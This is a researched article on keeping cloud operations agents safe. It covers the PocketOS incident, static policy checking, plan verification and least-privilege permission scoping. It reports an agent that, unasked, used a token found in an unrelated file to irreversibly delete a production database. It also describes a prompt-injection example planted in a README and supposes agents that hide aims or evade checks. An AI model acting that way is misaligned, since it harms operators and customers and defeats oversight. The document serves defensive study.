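# Keeping privileged AI agents safe in the cloud: runtime monitoring, static checks, limited access and human approval

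## AI agents with wide powers over cloud systems

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a situation, calls tools to act on it and reads the results. Companies now use agents to run cloud systems, which are the rented computers, disks and networks behind many online services. The agents diagnose faults, change configurations and delete resources, often with the permissions of a human engineer. Engineers have four main ways to keep them safe: analysing permissions, plans and code beforehand, limiting the agents' access, requiring a person's approval, and monitoring the agents while they work. The people who build and study these systems disagree about how far each method can be relied on.

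### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Two accounts come from parties with a stake in the incident. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database.

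By Crane's account, the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where engineers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. A credential is a secret, such as an access token, that lets whoever holds it act with certain permissions. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which on Railway is the persistent disk that holds a service's data. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. The founder had created this token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The request contained only the command "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume in production, the live system that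 customers use, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups on the same volume disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane writes that he spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

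Abdelwahab confirms the main points of this account. The agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and called the delete command on a production volume, and the API carried it out immediately (Railway has since added a 48-hour delay). He also reports that Railway recovered the database and that the customer was running again with all its data. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the founder later posted that Railway had recovered the more recent data.

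### What the agent touched, and how

The request went to Railway's control plane, the interfaces customers use to create, change and delete cloud resources. A control plane allows or refuses a request based on its credential. On many clouds, administrators group permissions into named sets called roles, which a person, program or agent can take on. One role might allow reading logs, and another deleting disks. A token carries the permissions its issuer gave it, and anyone who copies the token gets them too. When critics told the PocketOS founder that he had allowed the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. He and Railway disagree over whether the company offered tokens with a narrower scope.

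With infrastructure as code, engineers describe the resources they want in files instead of sending commands to a control plane one at a time. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with what exists, prints a plan of what it will create, change or delete, and then makes the calls. A person or a program can read the plan before anything changes. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's dashboard works similarly. It collects a user's edits into a batch, shows the differences, and changes nothing until the user deploys them. The agent sent its request directly, which bypassed these review steps.

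Unlike a deployment script, an agent follows a sequence of steps that nobody wrote in advance. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides the agent's loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget, or refuses to continue. At PocketOS, the error message from one step became the input to the next. This gave the agent the idea of deleting a volume, which led it to search for a token.

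Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in running live services, put the same loop into a formula for operations work. At each step the agent draws a decision *d* from a policy π:

*d* ~ π(*B*, *O*, *G*, *K*, *T*, *P*)

Here *B* is how likely the agent currently considers each possible cause, *O* is everything it has observed so far, and *G* is the graph of which service depends on which. *K* is operational knowledge such as written procedures, *T* is the catalogue of tools, and *P* is the set of policies and permissions that bind the agent. The agent may decide to run a query or a test, change the system, hand over to a person, or stop. It may make only those changes that it is allowed to make without a new human decision. According to the survey, the restrictions in *P* cannot be relaxed by further evidence, though such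 evidence can make *B* more precise.

The design must meet that last condition, and PocketOS shows how it can fail to. The agent found a credential while searching through files, so the search itself expanded what the agent could do.

### What operators report

Cursor is a coding tool that ended up doing operations work, but other agents are built for operations. One is Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running). *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) describes how it goes through logs, metrics, code changes and deployment records to find the cause of an incident. Teams at Microsoft use it at different levels of autonomy. Sometimes it only helps an engineer investigate, but it resolves some issues alone, within role-based access and human approval checks.

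In a Microsoft demonstration, a web application failed its health check because its database no longer accepted public connections. The agent reopened public access and added a firewall rule. In another incident, it traced an overloaded virtual machine to runaway processes and killed them. A person clicked to approve. These fixes are routine, but the right one depends on information outside the alert. If a security team had closed the database on purpose, the same repair would reverse its decision.

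In April, AbdulAziz reported that the agent had handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously inside Microsoft over nine months. By late August the agent covered over 3,000 internal services and had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, "with up to 50% resolved autonomously", according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile, because half of 1.5 million is 750,000, about twenty times the count from less than five months earlier. Use may have grown that fast, "handled" and "resolved" may mean different things, or "up to 50%" may describe the best services rather than the average.

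AbdulAziz also reports that one product group, Azure App Service, cut the time it takes to contain a live incident to three minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours when people worked without an agent. But a gap that wide would also appear if the agent handled only the simple incidents.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, quotes a manager at Amazon Ads on the results from nine teams that used its DevOps Agent in April and May 2026. On average, 86% of their tickets received an automated analysis of the cause, investigation time fell by 58%, and mean time to resolution improved by 33%. Most of the agent's work is diagnosis. AWS says it then provides a plan with steps to resolve the incident, check that the fix worked and revert it if necessary. The Ads team has only begun to experiment with other agents that use these plans to deploy fixes themselves.

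Each of these companies sells the agent it is reporting on, and the headline figures leave out how often a repair made matters worse. Independent research does not provide the missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classed them by what each did when researchers evaluated it, not by what its designers intended. Fourteen were copilots, which give advice while a person does the work. Six were read-only investigators, which choose their own queries but change nothing. Two could change a running system, both within tight limits. One of these was evaluated in a user study and the other in a set of interactive testbeds. Neither has been tested in a controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and side effects, the only kind of evidence that Zhao and colleagues accept for a claim about outcomes.

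Evidence from production systems is also scarce in cloud research more broadly. In *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, Balasubramanian (2026) mapped research on the reliability and scalability of cloud systems. Of 1,003 studies whose abstracts showed how researchers tested their idea, 15.8% used production data or a production deployment. The rest relied on simulations, prototypes and testbeds. Companies say that agents already resolve thousands of incidents in live systems, but the published evidence on agents that change such systems consists of a couple of small evaluations.

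### Why the agents get wide access

Limiting an agent to one system, an obvious response to PocketOS, is awkward because a fault in the cloud can involve several services. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release keeps objects in a cache with no size limit, so memory fills up. The program begins to stall while it clears memory, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service, a separate program, gets no timely answer and retries. The retries add traffic, which slows everything further, until the service misses its performance target and an alert fires.

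The alert is a symptom, and an engineer or agent who looks only at checkout will find a service that works as its programmers intended. Restarting the payment service reduces the delay for a while, but fixing the fault requires rolling back the release. To discover this, the agent has to trace requests from checkout to payments, check memory use, and connect the start of the trouble with a deployment record. After the rollback, it still has to confirm that the queues have drained.

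AWS describes applications that span dozens of small services and several accounts, where an incident's root cause may be a badly configured pool of database connections, a new release with an inefficient query, or another company's rate limit. Microsoft (2026) has announced connectors that let its agent investigate Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own.

Since each step depends on what the last one found, nobody can list the needed permissions before the incident. Any such list will grant more than most incidents require and still omit permissions that a few need. Operators who want the agent to be useful at three in the morning have a reason to grant too many permissions rather than too few. The products allow this. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can have the agent automate any operation that they perform through the Azure command line, with support for virtual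 machines, storage, networks and databases.

This argument justifies wide read access much better than wide write access. In the payment example, the agent must look almost everywhere but change only one thing. Wide read access is also risky, because an agent can sometimes read credentials, which is how the PocketOS agent got its token.

### Three sources of harm

An agent can do damage by mistake while working on the task its operator set. The PocketOS deletion looks like such a case. When the founder asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates its explanation after the event and has no log of its reasons to consult. Still, the explanation fits the facts that both sides report.

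The agent's wrong guess about a volume was a factual error, but such an error explains less well why it used a token made for another purpose. Using that token was overstepping, and an agent with perfect knowledge of Railway's volumes might have done it too.

An outsider can also cause an agent to do harm. Agents read web pages, files, emails and the output of tools, all of which reaches the model as text alongside the operator's instructions. An attacker who controls some of that text can plant commands in it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant whose user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README, the notes that come with the code, instructing any AI to download and run a certain program. The agent fetches the project, reads the notes and runs the program with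 its own permissions, which the attacker does not have.

The more permissions a cloud agent has, the more an attacker can gain from it. Dehghantanha lists over-broad tokens as the typical precondition for attacks through cloud interfaces. These attacks let an intruder move between systems or run up the victim's bill. Attackers have many ways to reach operations agents, because the error logs and support tickets these agents read often contain text that outsiders wrote.

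Finally, an agent might pursue an aim that neither its operator nor an attacker gave it. Training shapes what a model tends to do, and developers cannot fully inspect the result. A model could therefore learn to pursue other aims, such as wider access or its own continued operation, while also doing its assigned work. The two accounts of PocketOS contain no evidence of this, since the deletion was a poor way of doing the assigned task. The possibility matters when designing safeguards because such an agent could plan around them. Unlike an agent that is simply mistaken, it would have a reason to make its actions look harmless, and might split a forbidden change into innocuous steps or wait until nobody was checking.

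These cases can look identical at the control plane because a single call doesn't show why the agent made it. Railway's API received a valid token and a valid command, and Abdelwahab writes that it treated the request just as it would have treated one from an automated deployment.

### Where the four safeguards act

The events that lead to a harmful action begin well before it, when somebody grants access. At PocketOS, this happened when the founder created the token for web domains. The principle of least privilege, which is that an actor gets only the permissions its task needs, applies at this stage.

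A static check analyzes permissions, code or a plan before execution. Engineers can run one on a role or token as soon as they define it, to find out what its holder could do. They can run another on a plan or a set of infrastructure files that the agent has written, before the agent acts on them.

Next, the agent proposes a specific action, such as deleting a volume. An approval gate holds the action until a person allows it.

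Runtime monitoring checks what an agent does while it works, and it takes two forms. Runtime enforcement tests each proposed action against explicit rules just before the control plane executes it, and blocks any action that breaks a rule. Behavioural detection examines the trace, the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results, and raises an alarm if the agent appears to have departed from its task. The alarm can come early, for example when an agent with a job in staging starts to search unrelated files for tokens, or only after a deletion has taken effect.

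## Checking permissions, plans and code before anything runs

The main advantage of a static check over testing is that it can cover every possible request. An engineer can test whether AWS would let one user read one file, but can't test every combination of user, file and network address. A static check treats those values as unknowns and analyzes them all together. A proof that no request breaks a requirement holds as long as the check's model of the system is right.

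Static checks also help because they run before the agent acts. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too little time for anyone to respond to an alarm. A static check finds the fault earlier, when it can be fixed by editing a line of text, and adds no delay at runtime.

### How a policy becomes a formula

Amazon checks access policies this way on a very large scale. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Amazon's tool Zelkova, which translates policies into logic.

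An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each one allows or denies something, and specifies who is asking, which action they want and which resource they want it on. It may add conditions, such as the network a request must come from. AWS refuses every request by default. An allow statement overrides the default, and a deny statement overrides any allow, whatever their order. A policy therefore permits a request exactly when this formula is true (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

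(some allow statement matches) ∧ ¬(some deny statement matches)

The engineer writes the requirement in the same language, as a second policy that permits everything acceptable and nothing else. Call the real policy *P* and the requirement *R*. Zelkova then looks for a request that satisfies

*P* ∧ ¬*R*

It uses an SMT solver for the search. This is a program that takes a formula about strings, numbers and similar values, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Here, such values describe a request that *P* allows and *R* forbids. If the solver proves that none exist, the requirement holds for every possible request.

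Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course folder. The policy lets everybody read the folder but denies students the file of exam answers. People with no connection to the university can therefore read the answers, because "everybody" includes them and they are not students. Someone thinking only about students would miss this and approve the policy. Some AWS customers had been searching their policies for risky patterns, such as a wildcard in place of a name. Such searches are unreliable because they do not fully account for what a policy's statements mean together.

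These questions can in theory be extremely hard to solve, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen ones within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something Zelkova cannot handle. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Zelkova*, the system grew to more than a billion solver queries a day within five years of its launch.

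### Can this role delete a production volume?

Suppose an operations agent works under a role called ops-agent, and its policy has two statements. One allows ops-agent to delete any volume. The other denies everyone the deletion of volumes whose "environment" tag is "production", a tag being a label that engineers attach to a resource. The live customer database is on a volume called vol-7, and the engineers require that ops-agent can never delete it. For deletion requests from this role, the solver has to satisfy

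¬(the volume has an environment tag ∧ the tag is "production") ∧ the volume is vol-7

It succeeds with vol-7 and no environment tag. If somebody forgot to tag the production volume, the deny statement does not match, and the allow statement permits the request. Zelkova's encoding exposes such cases because it gives each ordinary condition a variable for whether the value is present in the request.

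The engineers could instead allow deletion only of volumes tagged "staging", so that deleting an untagged volume is denied by default. But the solver would find another counterexample, in which somebody has tagged vol-7 "staging" by mistake. The policy doesn't fix the tags' values, so the solver can try any of them. The engineers can either deny the deletion of vol-7 by name or work out who can change its tags, which may include ops-agent.

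The check's usefulness depends heavily on how they word the requirement. If the requirement had been "ops-agent must not delete any volume tagged production", the solver would have correctly proved that the original policy complies, but the untagged database would still have been exposed.

Missing values cause trouble in real policy languages too. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that differ only in a prefix on one condition. Without the prefix, the queue accepts messages only from one named source. The prefix makes the condition apply only if the request states a source, so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out. Zelkova classified both policies correctly, but it did not yet show users the offending request, a feature they planned to add.

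A role's access rarely depends on one policy. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role named Ace that tries to read photos belonging to another AWS account. AWS permits this if the policy on the photos grants access to Ace's account and a policy within that account passes the access on to Ace. Taken alone, the policy on the photos seems to refuse Ace, because it mentions only the account. A tool that analysed the two policies separately, and reported access only if both allowed Ace, would wrongly conclude that Ace cannot read the photos. For a safety check, missing access that exists is worse than reporting access that does not.

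Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how Amazon's engine combines policies, and used Zelkova to analyse each individual policy. They ran about 1,500 test cases through the model and the real engine, and the results always matched. They also built a version from Amazon's public documentation, which got two edge cases wrong, and Amazon has since corrected the documentation. The tests are good evidence that the model is accurate, but they don't prove it, and they assume that Zelkova interprets individual policies correctly. Amazon could run the tests because it owns the engine, whose code is closed to outsiders. Another way to make a model match the engine more closely is to design the policy language with analysis in mind, as Amazon did with the language that *Cedar* (2024) presents.

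### Checking a change to the infrastructure

Permissions determine everything a role can do. With infrastructure as code, engineers can also examine a specific change before it is made. A scanner checks Terraform's plan against rules such as "no plan may delete a database" and stops the deployment if the plan breaks one.

One of Amazon's internal tools runs a more demanding check on proposed changes to organisation-wide policies, which limit what anyone in the organisation can do. Before a change takes effect, the tool uses the model from Barnett and colleagues to confirm that it opens no forbidden access. The tool also confirms that applications keep the permissions they need. An agent's repair could allow forbidden access or remove needed permissions, and a scanner that checked only for excessive access would miss an outage caused by too little access.

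Checking whether code does what its user wanted is much harder. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, attempted this for Ansible, a language for configuring remote machines. The mistakes they saw in model-written programs are easy to miss. In a task to set a value in a settings file, some programs searched for a line starting with "key" instead of "key=", so they could also overwrite a setting called "keys". Other programs tried to install a package under a name that not all versions of Linux use.

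The Astrogator system relies on a formal query, a precise statement of the task in wording close to ordinary English. The user confirms that the query matches their intention, without having to read any Ansible code. Astrogator then interprets the Ansible program symbolically, with unknowns in place of actual values, and compares its effects with the query.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. That could be useful to an engineer who would otherwise review everything by hand, but it is weak justification for letting an agent run every program that passes.

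Even a perfect verifier could pass a program that does something unwelcome, because people leave details out of their queries. For example, "Create a file at /some/path" doesn't specify the file's contents or owner. Councilman and colleagues expect the programs that satisfy a query to include all those the user would accept, and usually others too. They also doubt that their method of verification would work for every language.

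### Verifying the agent's own plan

Soteria, a system from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, applies static checking to what an agent intends to do. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, start from written policy documents and descriptions of the agent's tools. A language model drafts formal rules from these, and people correct and complete them. Some rules are contracts for a single tool, which state what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Others govern the order of calls. An airline's rule that nobody may cancel a reservation after flying part of it becomes

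for every call *c* that cancels reservation *x*, there is an earlier call *c′* that checked *x* and found no flights flown

A cloud operator might require in the same way that every deletion of a volume follows a successful check of its backup.

When a task arrives, the agent writes a plan in a small formal language. The plan is a graph in which each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions on earlier results decide which step comes next. The agent can build the plan from a library of verified sub-plans, such as "cancel" and "refund". Soteria then translates the plan and the rules into Dafny, an automated program verifier, and tries to prove that every call meets its tool's contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules.

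He et al. give the example of a plan that looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The plan has no step to check whether the customer has already flown. Soteria rejects it before the agent calls any tool and reports the broken rule to the planner. If all eight retries fail, Soteria proceeds with the strongest partly verified plan. The agent uses the plan as a guide and may deviate from it during execution, but a separate monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

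The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. There were 50 tasks on airline reservations, 114 on retail orders, and 43 on terminal, file and document work. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three existing guardrail systems, and counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 56% and 46.5% for the best alternative. Soteria had no rule violations with any of the four models.

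The zero is less impressive than it sounds. He and colleagues count violations against the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor brings the count to zero whatever the plan looks like. To separate the parts, they added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Successful tasks (GPT / Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
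| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 | 44% / 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 24 | 46% / 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 22 | 50% / 38% |
| With the runtime monitor as well | 0 | 0 | 60% / 62% |

Verification alone barely reduced the violations. With sub-plans, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans eventually passed the verifier, so most of its remaining violations probably came from the agent departing from a plan that Soteria had proved safe. Soteria's strict mode forbids such departures but also refuses harmless extra steps. Because He and colleagues did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, their results cannot show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place.

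Checking a plan before it runs has a clear advantage for rules that require a later step. In the file tasks, for example, an agent that writes a file must then read it back. A guardrail that checks one call at a time can block a bad write, but it cannot ensure that the agent reads the file back after a good one. Soteria can reject a plan that omits the read. Operations work has many rules like this, such as confirming after a rollback that the queues have drained.

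None of the tasks involved running a cloud. The terminal and file tasks are probably the closest, and Soteria succeeded on only 9.3% to 18.6% of them, depending on the model. Soteria also rejects plans that contain loops, which is awkward for operations, where "wait and check again until the service is healthy" is a normal instruction. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 to about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents for the unguarded agent.

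### When there is no finished program to check

Soteria can verify a plan because it makes the agent write one. Many agents instead choose each step after reading the result of the last, as in the payment-service incident, where nobody could have planned the rollback before tracing the delay to a new release. Barke and Murali (2026) observe in *Agents as Software* that an agent's "program" is scattered across prompts, tools, memory and workflows. The agent may also rewrite parts of it while working, so an earlier analysis may no longer describe the program that is running.

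*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and compares their methods by when the checks happen. Fifteen studies check before execution, so people or programs can reject a plan before the agent does anything irreversible. Most of these need a finite workflow specified in advance. Eight check at runtime. Their methods can handle a plan that the agent makes up as it goes, but they cannot verify actions it has not yet generated, and their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps. Dantas and colleagues still consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents.

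An agent can also write a new plan whenever it learns something, as Soteria's agent does at each turn of a conversation. This narrows the gap but requires more planning, and it doesn't fix errors in the model of the cloud. Soteria's proofs assume that each tool behaves as described in its contract. If the contract for "delete volume" omits the fact that this also deletes the backups on the volume, a plan can pass every check and still destroy them. The cloud may also change between the check and the action.

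Somebody also has to write the rules that these checks enforce. In work by He and colleagues, this took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. While auditing their results, the researchers still found rules that they had encoded wrongly or left out. Language models cannot yet reliably translate ordinary language into formal rules. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. That range may not hold elsewhere, since the reviewers give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer reduces the number of rules that customers have to write. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that the service works out what access a customer's policies permit, then has the customer identify which of that access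 was intended.

A rule also covers only what its author thought to describe. Barke and Murali imagine an email agent that must read a message before replying to it. If the agent reads the message, leaks a password and then replies, it still satisfies the rule, because the vocabulary for writing rules has no term for leaking. They suggest forbidding everything the rules do not expressly allow, as AWS policies already do.

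The best defence of static checking is that it can analyse the limits around the agent instead of the agent itself. A proof that a role cannot delete vol-7 holds for every request anyone could make with that role, whether the agent has made a mistake, is following an attacker's planted instructions or is pursuing an aim of its own. The proof also holds however often the agent's program changes, because it does not refer to that program.

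I find no comparable shortcut for actions the agent does need.

A role that must delete old staging volumes can delete the wrong one, and analysing its permissions will not reveal this mistake. The proof also covers only the credentials that somebody thought to analyse.

### What a check would have found at PocketOS

A static check could have tested the founder's token against the requirement "this token may change only web domains", and a request to delete a volume would have been a counterexample. The check could have run on the day he created the token, without any knowledge of the agent, but it would have needed a description of Railway's permissions that a program can analyse. It is less clear what he could have done about the result, since he and Railway disagree over whether the company offered narrower tokens.

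A check limited to the credentials intended for the agent would have missed the problem, because the agent found this token in an unrelated file. Scanning the files for stored secrets, a much simpler static check, might have found the token first. An infrastructure code scanner would have had no code to check, because the agent sent its command directly to the API.

Checking the agent's plan at the start would probably not have helped either, because the agent only thought of deleting a volume after the credential mismatch. If it had been required to submit a new plan at that point, a rule against deleting production volumes could have stopped it. However, applying that rule would have required a reliable record of which volumes were in production, because the request didn't include that information.

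## Giving the agent only the access its task needs

An agent whose role lacks permission to delete volumes cannot delete the wrong one, whatever leads it to try, so nobody has to judge its intentions. This is the best argument for least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formalised in 1975. Monitors and human reviewers have to recognise a harmful action, and a more capable agent may be better at disguising one. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that withholding a credential gives the same protection however capable the agent becomes.

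Limiting an agent's access fails if the agent can get the same power another way, as it did at PocketOS. Under least privilege, an agent's access includes every credential it can find.

### Ways to narrow a credential

Engineers can restrict a role by operation, resource, or both. For example, a role that can only read the payment service's logs is restricted in both ways.

They can also set a permission ceiling, a limit that no later grant can exceed. Railway applies one when an outside application asks a user for access. According to Railway's *scopes and user consent*, an application may request administrator access, but if the user is an ordinary member, the token gives only a member's access. Similarly, an agent with a ceiling can use only the permissions that both its role and the ceiling allow.

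Short-lived credentials limit how long access lasts. The access tokens described in Railway's *login and tokens* expire after one hour. The PocketOS agent found a long-lived token, whereas a one-hour token forgotten in a file would probably have expired before the agent found it. However, applications that need longer access can use a refresh token to get new access tokens without involving the user, so a forgotten refresh token would pose the same risk as a long-lived token.

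Finally, an organisation can grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards. Noyan points out that this was rarely practical for human staff, because somebody had to change the permissions each time. Companies instead settled for roles that cover whatever an employee's job might involve. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program could read it and choose the permissions in well under a second.

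### Excess and shortage

Let *G* be the set of permissions an agent holds and *R* the set its task requires. The agent can then have two kinds of wrong permissions:

excess = permissions in *G* but not in *R*

shortage = permissions in *R* but not in *G*

Take the payment-service incident again. The agent has to read traces, memory use and deployment records, and then roll back the payment service. Suppose the cloud has no separate permission for rolling back one service, only a "manage releases" permission that covers both payments and checkout. The engineers start with a broad role and cut it down:

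| What the agent holds | Excess | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| The three read permissions, "manage releases" and volume deletion | roll back checkout, delete volumes | none |
| The same without volume deletion | roll back checkout | none |
| The same without "manage releases" as well | none | roll back payments |
| A guess based on the checkout alert: read traces, restart checkout | restart checkout | read memory use, read deployment records, roll back payments |

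The first cut removes only access the agent doesn't need. The second removes the remaining excess, but it also removes access the agent needs to fix the fault, so the agent can only find it. The guess in the last row leaves the agent with unnecessary access while withholding some that it needs. Making the guess stricter or more generous overall would not correct this, because it is based on a wrong idea of what the task involves.

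A standing role makes some excess unavoidable. If one role has to serve tasks with requirements *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *Rₙ* and never fall short, it must contain all of them:

*G* ⊇ *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Rₙ*

During the first task, the agent therefore also holds everything that only the other tasks need.

Excess permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Some unused permissions are still necessary, since a team may go months without a rollback and then need one urgently, but such cases can hardly account for the 99% that went unused.

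One reason for the imbalance is that too little access stops work immediately, while too much does no harm until somebody misuses it. People therefore tend to fix missing access by granting more than the task needs. For example, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the user jjao had trouble with a token that covered one workspace. Jjao was advised to use a token for the whole account, and it worked.

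### The dispute over PocketOS's token

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the excess access at PocketOS was avoidable. Crane says nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was effectively a master key. He writes that Railway gave no warning when he created this one, and that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete production volumes.

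Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. An account token gives access to everything in the user's account, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, which can be restricted further to a single environment, such as staging. Users can also grant outside applications selected permissions through OAuth, a login standard. The PocketOS token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

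Railway's documentation supports the company on whether tokens can be limited by environment and resource. A version of its *Public API Reference* from before the incident describes project tokens that work in only one environment. Crane has the better case on limiting tokens by operation. The table in Railway's *Public API* classifies the three kinds of token by what they can reach, and lists none limited to one kind of action, such as changing domains. If the domains belonged to live services, as seems likely, any token for managing them had to reach production, so even the narrowest one available might have been able to delete the production database.

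When Railway launched OAuth access in January, three months before the deletion, it acknowledged that users had been forced to create tokens by hand and hope they had set the permissions correctly (Railway, 2026). Its authentication guide tells developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job, which is sound advice, but they can only choose from the tokens Railway offers.

A credential can also have more power than its issuer intended. In October 2026, an attacker partly escaped the isolation around a build on Railway and obtained a credential that the build servers used. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway had meant it only for completing builds. But the internal system that scheduled builds accepted it as a trusted client, so the attacker could read records of other builds, including some of the secrets passed to them. This was one step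 in an attack that exposed customer variables from up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces. To measure a credential's excess access, engineers therefore have to know what each system will accept it for, which may differ from what its label suggests.

### Choosing permissions from the task description

Noyan tested whether a program can choose an agent's permissions by reading its task. The test used 600 written tasks for six departments of an invented company. Each task came with a list of the minimum permissions it needed, from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31 points across all 15.

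The system grants a permission only if it passes three filters. The first is a limit on the department's permissions. The second is a classifier based on RoBERTa-large, a small language model, which Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks to predict a task's permissions from its description. The third is a list of forbidden pairs of permissions.

On the other 100 tasks, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the points, and the ceilings and classifier together removed 84.4%. These percentages include permissions that the system removed by mistake. With both, the average task kept 4.85 of the 31 points, and about half a point of that was excess.

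However, 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that average precision (the share of granted permissions that are needed) be at least 0.90. None of the settings met both conditions. The strictest setting reduced the classifier's average excess to 0.42 points, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. The loosest setting lowered that share to 16% but more than doubled the excess, to 0.97 points.

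Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model given six examples and no special training, withheld needed access on only 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary access on 42%. At the same thresholds, RoBERTa-large withheld needed access on 21% and granted unnecessary access on 23%.

More capable models make both errors too. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) summarises a study in which frontier models had to infer the permissions for a task. They omitted some permissions that the chain of actions needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. The study concludes that making models more cautious or more permissive would not solve the problem. Agents also do not reliably choose the less powerful option. Parkinson and colleagues report that, in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough, six of eleven agents picked a more powerful one in over 30%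 of cases.

Noyan's figures come from harmless, synthetic tasks that no agent carried out. An attacker who can influence the task description can also get the classifier to grant more access. In operations work, the description may not show what access the agent needs. For example, an alert that checkout is slow doesn't show that the agent will have to roll back payments. A classifier that read only the alert would probably guess, as in the last row of the table above.

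Better classifiers may not help much. Database reading accounted for 34% of the remaining excess access, weighted by risk, partly because a single permission covered both sensitive and harmless data. Noyan therefore expects splitting such permissions to help more than improving the classifier. Railway's tokens and the "manage releases" permission have the same problem.

### Removing dangerous pairs in advance

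Two permissions that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read a customer database and send web requests can leak the database. Noyan wrote three rules to break up such pairs before a task begins. If an agent can read a database, one rule removes its permission to send web requests and another removes its permission to send external email. Both rules exempt departments whose work requires the combination. If an agent can read uploaded files, the third rule removes its permission to send web requests, with no exceptions.

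With the classifier in place, the rules never removed anything, because it had not granted any forbidden pair. Noyan then applied them to the full department ceilings, to find out how much they would help if an attacker got past the classifier:

| Department | Reduction in risk points | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
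| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |
| Customer Success, Finance, Legal and Compliance | 0% | 0 of 270 |

This is a poor trade-off, and 56 of the 57 blocked tasks did not need both permissions in the pair. The 28 tasks in Data and Analytics needed web requests but not uploaded files. They lost web requests anyway, because every department's ceiling includes uploaded files. When Noyan removed the exceptions and put the classifier back, the rules made five more of the 100 test tasks impossible.

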